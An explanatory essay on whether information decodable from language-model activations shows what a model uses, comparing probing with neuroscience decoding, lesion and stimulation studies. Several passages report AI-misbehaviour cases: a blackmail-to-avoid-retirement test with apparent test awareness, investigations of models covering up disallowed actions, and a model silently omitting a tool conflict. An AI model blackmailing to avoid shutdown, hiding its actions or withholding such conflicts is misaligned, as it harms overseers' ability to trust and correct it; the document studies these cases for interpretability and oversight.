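# Does decodable information in activations show what a language model actually uses?

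## What is the difference between information a model carries and information it uses?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. To make the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, which anyone with access to the model can record but nobody can understand just by looking at them. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers mean. Many results in the field show that a particular piece of information, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the truth of a statement, can be recovered from them.

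After such a result, one might go from saying that X is in the activations to saying that the model uses X. Neuroscientists have long made the same inference from brain recordings, based on a principle called the decoder's dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. This inference can fail in several ways, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

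### Activations, probes and readouts

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so every token position has a running total, called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and neurons, which work within one position. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

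Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a simple hypothetical example of this process, a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two and raises the score of "Prize". Before the head copies the vector, no single position holds the information that the two words appear together.

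An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open model. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) divides a model at the chosen layer into an upstream system, which turns the text into the activation, and a downstream system, which turns the activation into an output. A tool that researchers build to read the activation takes in the same vector as the downstream system, but the two may use different information from it.

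The most common such tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from an activation. For example, to predict whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers run the model on a large set of labelled sentences, save an activation for each, and train the probe to predict the label from the activation, without changing the model. Then they test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

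A property counts as decodable when some readout beats chance on new cases, so a probe's score means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. If 85% of the test sentences had singular subjects, a probe that always predicted "singular" would score 85. For comparison, researchers also train the same probe on word vectors that ignore context, or on a copy of the model with random weights. Belinkov notes that even random features contain a good deal of recoverable information.

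A natural-language readout describes in sentences what an activation contains. A second language model, the verbalizer, writes it. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer who was about to retire it. The model declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that a readout included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

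### Four claims about one activation

Someone who announces that a readout found property Z in an activation may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that information about Z is present, so that knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about Z. The standard measure is mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where h is the activation, H(Z) is the initial uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. Harding points out that a probe's expected loss can never be lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting that loss from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For a yes-or-no property that splits the inputs evenly, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a loss of about 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about Z.

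That lower bound holds, but information about Z is easily preserved. The input text usually determines Z, and as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes, any transformation that gives different inputs different results keeps all the information in the input. A network that only scrambled its input reversibly would therefore still carry the information about Z.

A more demanding claim is that Z is easy to read. *Conditional probing* measures this with V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of functions, such as linear probes, can extract. A layer can increase V-information by putting Z into a form that a simple function can extract, even though processing can't create new information about the input. But a powerful enough probe can do this conversion itself. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who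 is fluent in German studying the brain of someone who isn't. By combining the brain's responses to various letter shapes, the mind-reader could find a pattern that marks every German verb, even though the person can't recognise German verbs.

Goedecke's other example is a row of zeros that "encodes" the prime numbers if one picks out the right positions. The zeros never vary, so they carry no information, and the decoding would fail a test on new cases. The German example is more troubling because it would pass that test.

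The third claim is that the model uses Z, meaning that the information is causally responsible for the output, so changing it changes the output accordingly. A probe score can't establish this. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes probing as "fundamentally correlational", and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) treats this caution as widely accepted. Harding proposes a counterfactual test, which reduces the information about Z in whatever form the downstream system decodes it, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Both the reduction and leaving the rest unchanged are difficult. Nobody knows in what form the downstream system decodes Z, so Harding uses a set of plausible probes as a substitute. One vector also carries information about many properties, so removing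 Z may damage something else.

Researchers sometimes distinguish between kinds of use. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of how language models handle geometric constraints in engineering sketches, separates whether an activation influences behaviour from whether changing that activation can steer behaviour.

The last claim is that a given sentence correctly describes what the state does. A sentence gives far more detail than a probe's label, and some of that detail may be wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on text about Korean historical records, the readout got the theme right but wrongly described the text as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Anyone can catch that error by checking the text, but a sentence about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked that way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)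 argues that a description can be specific enough to pick out an activation without explaining it. The claim that a sentence is correct also does not simply build on the other three claims, because a sentence may accurately describe information that the model never uses, and the readout may omit information that the model does use.

### A network with two numbers

A toy network shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Its activation consists of two numbers, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and its output is either positive or negative. Deleting a number means setting it to 0. Each property below holds on half of the inputs.

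In case 1, the output is the sign of a. The other number, b, is +1 when Z holds and −1 when it doesn't, and Z is unrelated to a. A probe for Z can score 100% by reading b. Deleting b on every input drops the probe to chance but never changes the output, so the network carries Z without using it.

Real networks can also carry information they don't use, because training penalises wrong outputs and may do nothing to remove idle information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task, and their probes recovered the property anyway. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and Sinha found a less clear-cut case in a truthfulness probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into features that could be removed separately, then removed them in groups.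 Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. The figure was 6% for groups of equal size that only the probe relied on, and 1% for random features. So the features that mattered only to the probe were not completely idle, unlike b in the toy, but they affected the output much less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

**Case 2.** The output is again the sign of a, and a encodes some property A. A different property, Z, agrees with A on 90% of inputs, so a probe for Z that reads a scores 90%. Deleting a makes the output independent of the input. On the 10% of inputs where A and Z disagree, the output always follows A. The network therefore uses the information a carries about A, but a researcher who had only the probe and deletion results could easily conclude that it uses Z.

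Testing the probe on inputs where A and Z disagree can reveal this mistake. If the test set contained no such inputs, the probe would score 100% and the error would be invisible. Deletion can't reveal it, because it removes the information about A and Z together, which is the second of the two difficulties with Harding's test. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a realistic version of the mistake, in which a probe for grammatical category may rely mainly on the identity of the word and still get the category right, because particular words tend to go with particular categories.

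In **case 3**, both a and b encode A, and the output is the sign of their sum. The sum is +2 or −2. Deleting either number changes the sum to +1 or −1 but keeps its sign. A researcher who deletes one number at a time will find that neither matters, although the network uses both and breaks when both are deleted together.

Something similar happens in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when researchers disable the head that normally does it. In one measurement, the backup compensated for only about 0.7 of the lost effect, leaving 0.3 for the researcher to see. In the toy example, both numbers are in use from the start and the compensation is complete.

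### Necessity and sufficiency

The third case requires distinguishing two ways a component can matter. A component is necessary for a behaviour if disrupting it alone breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back in a run where the behaviour is broken. Researchers often test both by patching, or replacing an activation with the one the model had on another input. In Case 1, a is necessary and sufficient for the right output, and b is neither.

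In Case 3, the answer depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose the network counts a sum of 0 as positive. If we copy the value of a from an input with a negative output into one with a positive output, the sum falls to 0 and the output stays positive, so a is not necessary for the positive output. If we patch in the other direction, the sum rises to 0 and the output turns positive, so a is sufficient. The same is true of b, so the two numbers act as an OR gate for the positive output. For the negative output they act as an AND gate, because each is necessary and neither is sufficient. The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit also contains an AND gate. The head's output and the vector for "Peace" are both necessary, but neither restores the answer alone, while the neuron that combines them is both necessary and sufficient.

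Deletion gives yet another result. Deleting a when the output is negative leaves a sum of −1, so a isn't necessary for the negative output by that test, although it is by patching. The results differ because deletion moves the sum by 1, the size of a, while patching moves it by 2, the difference between the two inputs. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar general result, that without further assumptions neither effect limits the size of the other. A report that a component "doesn't matter" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the component and on which inputs.

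Necessity and sufficiency apply to components, but the question about use concerns information. In Case 2, a passes the tests for both, yet the results don't show whether the network responds to A or to Z. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the main risks of patching, since a single patch transfers correlated variables together.

### Reading activations to learn why a model acted

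These distinctions matter in practice when a model has done something wrong. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of such incidents, which include attempts to cover up disallowed actions, "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted". This is a question about which information the model used, but the investigator's evidence often starts with a readout of information the model carried.

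In a case described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Readouts of its activations referred to deception, which seems at first to show that the model set out to mislead the user.

The researchers concluded otherwise, partly because the references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at any earlier token. A model computes the activation at a token of its own answer only after choosing that token, so the content of that activation could not have caused the choice. The absence of earlier references is weaker evidence, since a verbalizer can leave things out. A separate method, which traces the influence of internal features on an output,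 suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied more on that result than on the tool's. On this account, the references to deception reflect a mismatch that the model registered, much as b registers Z in Case 1, and the developers need to fix how the model weighs its own arithmetic against a tool's output. If the same content had driven the answer, they would have had to deal with a dishonest model.

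## Why did decoding the brain not settle what the brain represents?

Neuroscientists were the first to debate what decoding shows. In the early 2000s, they began training classifiers on brain scans, much as interpretability researchers now train probes on activations. The visual system was well suited to testing the decoder's dictum because researchers already knew from single-neuron recordings what some visual regions do.

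### Reading a grating from a brain scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through the oxygen level of the blood. Each scan gives one number per voxel, a block of tissue usually two or three millimetres wide. A typical voxel of visual cortex contains about 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016). Researchers used to average the voxels in a region and ask whether the region was more active in one condition than in another.

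*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains the newer method, pattern decoding, with a hypothetical experiment. On each of many trials, a volunteer looks at one of two gratings (striped patterns) tilted in different directions. The researchers measure activity in N voxels of the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, so each trial becomes a point in N-dimensional space. They train a linear classifier on part of the data to separate the two gratings, test it on the rest, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. If the mean accuracy is reliably above chance, the two gratings evoke distinguishable patterns of activity.

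Averaging across voxels can hide information about a stimulus. Suppose two voxels give the responses (3, 1) to one grating and (1, 3) to a grating with a different tilt. The average is 2 both times, so the region seems to respond equally to both tilts. Subtracting the second voxel's response from the first's distinguishes them, giving +2 for one grating and −2 for the other.

Haxby and colleagues (2001) used patterns in this way to challenge the idea that each kind of object has its own patch of cortex. They scanned people looking at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures, then compared the patterns from one half of the experiment with those from the other half (described in a review by Tong and Pratte, 2012). From the patterns, the researchers could identify which category a person was looking at, even after excluding the regions that responded most strongly to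 that category.

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, decoded a much finer detail, which of eight orientations a grating had. Their decoder combined 400 voxels from V1 and the neighbouring area V2. Its typical error ranged from 18 to 31 degrees across four people, compared with about 53 for guessing. For two of them, it did almost as well when trained on one day's scans and tested on scans from at least a month later. When people saw two overlapping gratings and attended to only one, the activity shifted towards the attended orientation.

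The success was surprising because V1 neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, which in monkeys are at most half a millimetre wide. A 3-millimetre voxel should therefore cover columns of every preference and respond about equally to all orientations. Kamitani and Tong suggested that the columns are slightly irregular, which leaves each voxel with a weak bias toward some orientations, and that the decoder pools hundreds of these biases. In their simulations, decoding was poor when the columns were perfectly regular, while slightly irregular columns gave results much like the real data.

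### The decoder's dictum and its premises

Results like these reveal what the brain represents only if one accepts the dictum's step from decodable to represented. Researchers seldom spelled out why one should. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If a classifier can tell apart the activity patterns from two conditions, the patterns carry information about the conditions.
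2. If the brain encodes something in the joint activity of many neurons (a population code), there must be a way to decode it, since other parts of the brain do so.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about something, in a format that lets the rest of the system use it.
4. A linear classifier is similar enough to the brain's own way of reading its signals to stand in for it.

It follows that when a linear classifier can decode something, the brain probably has it in a usable format and therefore represents it.

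The retina shows why the argument needs the claim about linear classifiers. Everything the brain can learn about a scene through the eyes is already in the firing of retinal cells, yet hardly anyone would say that the retina represents chairs. Cox (2014), whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, attributes the difference to format, since a neuron further along could not easily read object information from the retina's signals. On this view, vision mostly reformats information it already has. V-information, the measure from *Conditional probing*, similarly counts only the information a limited decoder can extract.

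Defenders of linear classifiers make the serious argument that these classifiers work roughly like neurons. Both add up weighted inputs and respond when the total is high enough, so if a linear classifier can extract a property from a pattern of activity, a single neuron that received the same pattern could too. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) made this a definition, calling a property "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can read it out.

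An experiment in the orientation study supports them. Kamitani and Tong trained linear decoders on the pixels of the grating images, whose stripes shifted position at random, and the decoders performed poorly at every difference in angle. The decoders succeeded when the researchers first passed the images through nonlinear filters resembling V1 neurons. The filters added no information about orientation but made it linearly readable, as V1 seems to do.

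The same reasoning rules out more powerful decoders. Kamitani and Tong, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, warn that a nonlinear decoder's results may reflect the tuning of the algorithm more than the tuning of the brain's neurons. Naselaris and colleagues (2011) add that a sufficiently powerful nonlinear decoder could decode almost any feature that a brain region contains only implicitly. Goedecke's German-speaking mind-reader is such a decoder. Researchers who train probes on language models later faced the same problem and devised control tasks to address it.

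### Linear classifiers are greedy too

Ritchie and colleagues accept that a linear readout is biologically plausible, but they deny that this makes a linear classifier a good stand-in for the brain. The brain's readout uses particular inputs with particular weights, whereas the classifier can use any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can capture, and with hundreds of voxels there are many. They therefore call classifiers, even linear ones, "informationally greedy". They cite a simulation in which a classifier reliably decoded a signal that contained no multi-voxel pattern and that the usual analysis of average activity could not detect.

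Their main example is orientation decoding. The dictum gives the right answer in this case, since V1 does represent orientation. The example is still awkward for the dictum because for years nobody could establish what signal in V1 the classifier was using.

An alternative to the column explanation is that V1 might respond slightly more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* explains how this bias alone could make orientation decodable. A left-tilted grating is roughly radial in the upper left and lower right of the visual field, so it would drive the parts of V1 that serve those two quarters more strongly. A right-tilted grating would favour the other two quarters, so a decoder could tell the gratings apart just by comparing quarters. Kamitani and Tong had anticipated this and evened out the responses along the radial dimension, but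 the average error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees.

Another explanation is that the orientation signal comes from the edge of the picture. Experimenters show gratings through a window, and where the stripes meet the rim, the image contains orientations and frequencies that the grating does not. A voxel with no preference for any orientation may therefore respond differently to two gratings. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* argues that this effect is the predominant source of orientation information in fMRI with voxels of a millimetre or more. If the signal came from columns, smaller voxels should strengthen it, because each would mix fewer columns. Reducing the voxels from 2 to 0.9 millimetres did not strengthen it. The pixel test would not have exposed the problem, because even a filter that ignores orientation can transform pixels nonlinearly.

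On the other side of the dispute, Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, argued that decoding can succeed without a preference map that spans V1. In the most thorough later study, *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) used scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They compared a model of each voxel that allowed for orientation preferences with one that did not. After accounting for edge effects, they still found a real orientation preference. It changed smoothly across V1 in a roughly radial map, whereas irregular columns would have produced a scattered one.

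Kamitani and Tong decoded orientation from V1, a region that does represent orientation, but their decoder probably relied mostly on a signal other than the fine-grained one they had in mind. Single-neuron recordings had established what V1 represents, and the decoding result added little to that. In a region studied only by decoding, researchers would have no way to notice that the decoder was using a different signal from the one they assumed.

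### A reader inside the brain

de-Wit and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion about who receives the information. Claude Shannon's model of communication has a transmitter, a channel and a receiver. In a decoding study the experimenter is the receiver, but the conclusions are about what other parts of the brain receive. They illustrate this with a thermostat. In one design, the heater stays on for as long as current flows through the wire. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater from off to on or back again. An engineer who measured only the current could not work out from it whether the heater was on.

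They also say that there is no such thing as objective information. That is hard to reconcile with mutual information, which we can calculate without mentioning any user. But their distinction between "potential" and "actual" information doesn't depend on that claim, and it corresponds closely to the difference between information that a system carries and information that it uses.

A decoder often combines voxels from all of V1, but each neuron in V2, the next stage of processing, receives input from only a small region of V1. Probably no neuron in V2 could compute the decoder's sum, though neurons in later areas sample more widely. This is less of a problem for decoding in language models, because later layers receive the whole vector that a probe reads.

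de-Wit and colleagues also discuss the map in V1. Neurons that respond to neighbouring points in the visual field lie next to each other, so an experimenter can tell where an object is by looking at where the activity is. Other neurons have no such view of the cortex. A patient known as DF has a recoverable map in V1 but is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to each other, and a patient known as AG has a normal-looking map and a massive blind area. These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. The damage may have disabled whatever normally reads V1, in which case healthy brains could still use the signals that make up the map. What the patients do establish is that an experimenter can decode a location that the patient can't report.

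For some applications, it is enough that the experimenter can decode the information. Someone using a scan to find out whether a coma patient is conscious does not need the rest of the patient's brain to use the same pattern.

### Could a weaker dictum survive?

Ritchie and colleagues find the inference from decoding to representation, stated or strongly implied, in studies and reviews by the people who developed the decoding methods. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini (2007), for example, define decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Not every decoding study makes this inference. Several have decoded a remembered or attended stimulus from V1 just to show that memory or attention affects early visual processing, and they draw no conclusion about representational content.

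The dictum fails for motion even if it is restricted to the region where decoding works best. Most neurons in V5/MT+ respond selectively to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet when Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion from fMRI, the classifier was right 86% of the time in V1 and 65% of the time in V5/MT+. The restricted dictum would therefore make V1 the brain's motion area. Seymour and colleagues did not draw that conclusion, and pointed to possible differences in how the two regions are organised. Later work attributed the gap in accuracy to a large-scale response bias found in V1 but not in V5/MT+.

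Failing to decode a property from a brain region also doesn't show that the region lacks it. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, compared scans with recordings from single neurons in monkeys' face-processing regions. Both methods revealed the direction a face was pointing. Neurons in the anterior regions also carried very strong information about the face's identity, but the classifier could not recover it from the scans. In one region, the same population of neurons carried both properties, yet only viewpoint could be decoded from the scans. Neurons with similar preferences for identity are only weakly clustered, so their differences largely cancel out within a voxel. Language models don't have this particular problem because researchers can record every activation exactly, but a property may still be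 present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The best answer comes from linking brain patterns to behaviour. In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out* (Williams, Dang and Kanwisher, 2007), people in a scanner judged the shape category of objects. The category could be decoded from activity patterns in the retinotopic cortex, which contains the early visual maps, and in the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which is further along the visual pathway. In LOC, but not in the retinotopic cortex, the pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out only some of the decodable patterns.

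This is much better evidence than accuracy alone, but it doesn't prove that the task depends on the information in LOC, or that it doesn't depend on the information in retinotopic cortex. LOC might carry information that only accompanies whatever the decision relies on, as Z accompanied A in the toy network. Activity in V1 has even predicted whether people experienced a visual illusion, and Ritchie and colleagues take this to mean that early processing affects later processing, not that V1 represents the illusion. De-Wit and colleagues raise the possibility that retinotopic cortex supplies the signals from which LOC computes the shape. If people's mistakes arise after that stage, the patterns in retinotopic cortex would be equally strong on correct and incorrect trials even though the task depends on them.

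### Distance from the boundary

Ritchie and colleagues want to keep decoding but improve on the dictum. They propose using a psychological model to predict how behaviour should vary with each pattern's position in activation space. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, take the model from signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a comparison of noisy evidence with a criterion. People take longer to decide when the evidence is close to the criterion, because it is ambiguous. A linear classifier's boundary serves the same purpose as the criterion. If a brain region supplies the evidence for a decision, and the classifier's boundary lies near the person's criterion, the person should respond faster when the pattern is farther from the boundary.

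They tested this by asking people to judge as fast as possible whether an object was animate. Across 92 images, people tended to respond faster when the activity pattern for an image was farther from the boundary in inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. A second experiment with 24 objects used magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity in milliseconds. The correlation between distance and reaction time was significant around the time when decoding was most accurate, and it continued afterwards. In both experiments the correlation came mainly from the animate objects, so distance predicted reaction time much less well for inanimate ones.

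The method deals with badly formatted information better than accuracy does, because the geometry of the decoded patterns predicts behaviour. But it can't exclude an unused copy of the evidence, which would have the same geometry. In the experiment with 92 images, the scans and the reaction times also came from different people, so the correlation is across images. Whatever makes a picture an especially clear example of an animal could both move its pattern away from the boundary and speed up the response, even if the decision relies on another region. Ritchie and colleagues say that such results point the way forward but are not sufficient. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, which applies the method to scenes, also states that the step from the correlation to behavioural relevance is an assumption.

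They also recommend comparing whole representational spaces. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how different the activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli, then compares the resulting table with another, such as one built from people's similarity judgements. Researchers also use RSA and a related score, CKA, to compare artificial networks with brains.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that a match of this kind can miss differences in how a network's units are organised. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For some networks, they added a training term that pulled units with the same favourite digit towards the same response profile. This turned generalist units into specialists, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The altered networks were about as similar to the ordinary networks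 as the ordinary networks were to each other, with RSA scores of 0.961 and 0.958 and a CKA score of 0.976 for both. But a measure of how the units were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The altered networks were also slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred digits, with 28% accuracy against 32%.

In recordings from the mouse retina and V1, about 5% of the neurons, if well chosen, were enough to bring the similarity scores close to their maximum. A high score may therefore provide little information about what the remaining neurons do.

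RSA compares stimuli and ignores which neurons tell them apart, so some of this insensitivity follows from its definition. The experiment matters because people cite such scores as evidence that a network works like the cortex. Bertram and colleagues still consider the scores informative about how well one can read out a population, and they don't claim that their own measure identifies causal circuits.

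### What the data can show about causes

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) examine more generally which causal conclusions brain scans can support. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and a decoding model predicts the condition from the activity. The condition may be a stimulus, which comes before the activity, or a response, which comes after it.

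A feature, such as the activity of one voxel, is relevant to an encoding model if it varies with the condition. It is relevant to a decoding model if removing it, while keeping all the others, makes the best possible prediction worse. Weichwald and colleagues assume that researchers can detect every statistical dependence and that causal effects never cancel out exactly. Even then, few of the conclusions are firm:

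| Condition | Model | If the feature is relevant | If it is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Encoding | It is an effect of the stimulus | It is not an effect of the stimulus |
| Stimulus | Decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Response | Encoding | It may be a cause of the response | It is not a cause of the response |
| Response | Decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

A decoder can rely on a voxel that has nothing to do with the stimulus. Suppose the stimulus S is +1 or −1, and unrelated background activity N is also +1 or −1. One voxel measures S + N. Another measures only N, so by itself it predicts S no better than chance. A decoder that uses only the first voxel can reach 75% accuracy, because half the time the sum is 0 and it has to guess. A decoder that uses both reaches 100% by subtracting the second voxel from the first, which gives S exactly, so it gives the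 second voxel as large a weight as the first.

Decoding can just as easily make a region look irrelevant when the stimulus does affect it. If the stimulus drives one region and that region drives another, adding the second region to a decoder that already uses the first won't improve it.

Using both models on the same data resolves some of these cases. If a feature varies with the stimulus but doesn't help the decoder, the stimulus must affect it indirectly, because the other features already contain all its information about the stimulus. A feature that helps the decoder but doesn't vary with the stimulus provides context, like N in the example. Weichwald and colleagues applied this method to electrical recordings from 18 people who were either resting or planning to reach for a target. They concluded that the instruction to plan affected some higher areas, including the precuneus, only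 through other brain activity.

The combination helps less in the response rows of the table, which are the ones that bear on use. It can rule out a feature as a direct cause of the response, but it can't confirm one, because something unmeasured may drive both the feature and the response. In the study by Williams and colleagues, for example, people may have paid more attention on some trials, which could have strengthened the pattern in LOC and separately improved their answers. The same doubt applies to reaction times. An experimenter can remove it for a stimulus by choosing at random what to show, but can't use a scanner to set the state of a brain region at random. That requires intervening on the brain itself, such as by inactivating or stimulating the region.

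## What did lesions and stimulation add to decoding in neuroscience?

Researchers were intervening on brains well before they trained classifiers on scans. Some of the most convincing work tested whether monkeys use direction-selective neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) to judge motion. Motion was harder to decode from scans of the V5/MT+ region, which includes MT, than from scans of V1.

### Changing the motion signal in MT

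Newsome, Britten and colleagues investigated this in rhesus monkeys (*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, 1990). The monkeys watched a patch of dots in which some moved in one direction while the rest jumped to random positions. The monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. A monkey's threshold was the smallest percentage of dots moving in the same direction at which it chose correctly on 82% of trials.

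The researchers first destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT with a neurotoxin. The next day, the monkey's thresholds were three to eight times as high as before in the half of the visual field that the damaged area serves, and unchanged in the other half. The monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stationary gratings in the affected half as well as before.

So the monkey had lost something specific to motion, but the lesion didn't show what MT contributed. Newsome and colleagues considered an extreme possibility, in which MT merely keeps another area active with a steady, non-specific input, and that other area carries the signals about direction. Recordings showed that MT's own signals were at least good enough for the task, although the monkey might not have used them. One neuron had a threshold of 4.4%, against 6.1% for the monkey on the same trials. (The neuron's threshold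 is that of an imaginary observer who compares its firing with that of a twin neuron that prefers the opposite direction.)

In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome altered the activity of MT neurons while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. MT neurons with the same preferred direction sit together in columns, so one electrode can stimulate a cluster of them. On half of the trials, the researchers passed a current of 10 microamps through the electrode, in 200 pulses a second, for as long as the dots were visible. The current shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the cluster's preferred direction.

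A change in general drive might have made the judgements better or worse, but it wouldn't have pushed them towards the direction the recordings predicted, so the experiment meets the definition of use. The monkeys were watching real dots during the stimulation, which also helped. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in visual cortex, explains that combining current with a visual stimulus could produce a more natural pattern of activity.

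### Silencing an area that predicts the choice

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) predict a monkey's choices much better than MT neurons, which predict them only weakly. While the monkey watches the motion, the firing of LIP neurons looks like a running total of the evidence. It rises if the evidence favours a target in their part of the visual field, and rises more steeply when the motion is stronger.

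Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas in two macaques and then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing. They measured how well a neuron predicted the monkey's choice by its choice probability, which is the probability that the neuron fires more on a random trial ending in one choice than on a random trial ending in the other, when the stimulus is the same. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron doesn't predict the choice. They measured the monkey's sensitivity to motion by how steeply its choices changed with motion strength.

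| Area | Mean choice probability | Sessions with the area silenced | Loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not significant) |

Someone who judged the areas only by how well they predicted the choice would have expected the opposite result. Katz and colleagues suggest that the signals in LIP may be feedback from elsewhere or a product of the monkeys' extensive training.

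The drug had reached LIP, as electrode recordings in every session showed that the neurons had stopped firing, over an estimated radius of 2.5 millimetres. Silencing LIP also changed behaviour in a control task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area 8.9% less often.

Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other areas had compensated for the silenced LIP and found none. Performance did not drift within or between sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, so that the LIP in the other hemisphere could contribute less, and again saw no clear change.

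Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find that monkeys compensated for the silencing of LIP. They mapped the relevant part of LIP in four macaques and silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were at first correct on only about 60% of trials when the correct target was on that side, and on 80 to 100% when it was on the other. The bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session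 to session.

Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier study had silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons, which would have made the effect weaker and the compensation faster. They conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time, which would have left little for LIP to do.

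The new result shows that LIP can influence these choices, but not that it supplies the evidence about motion. Silencing LIP mainly biased the animals against one side, while its effect on sensitivity varied from animal to animal. Silencing had also biased Katz and colleagues' monkeys when they chose freely and had no evidence to weigh. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* studied free choices that two monkeys made by looking or reaching, and it also suggests that LIP has a role in choosing eye movements. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that silencing LIP in one hemisphere should cause a bias, because LIP in the other hemisphere also represents the evidence for both options. If so, silencing one side can't show whether LIP supplies the evidence or helps choose the eye movement.

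Stimulating LIP hasn't settled the question either. In an earlier experiment, stimulation slightly biased choices and changed how long they took. But Katz and colleagues point out that current can also excite connected areas, and that the results fit explanations other than the accumulation of evidence.

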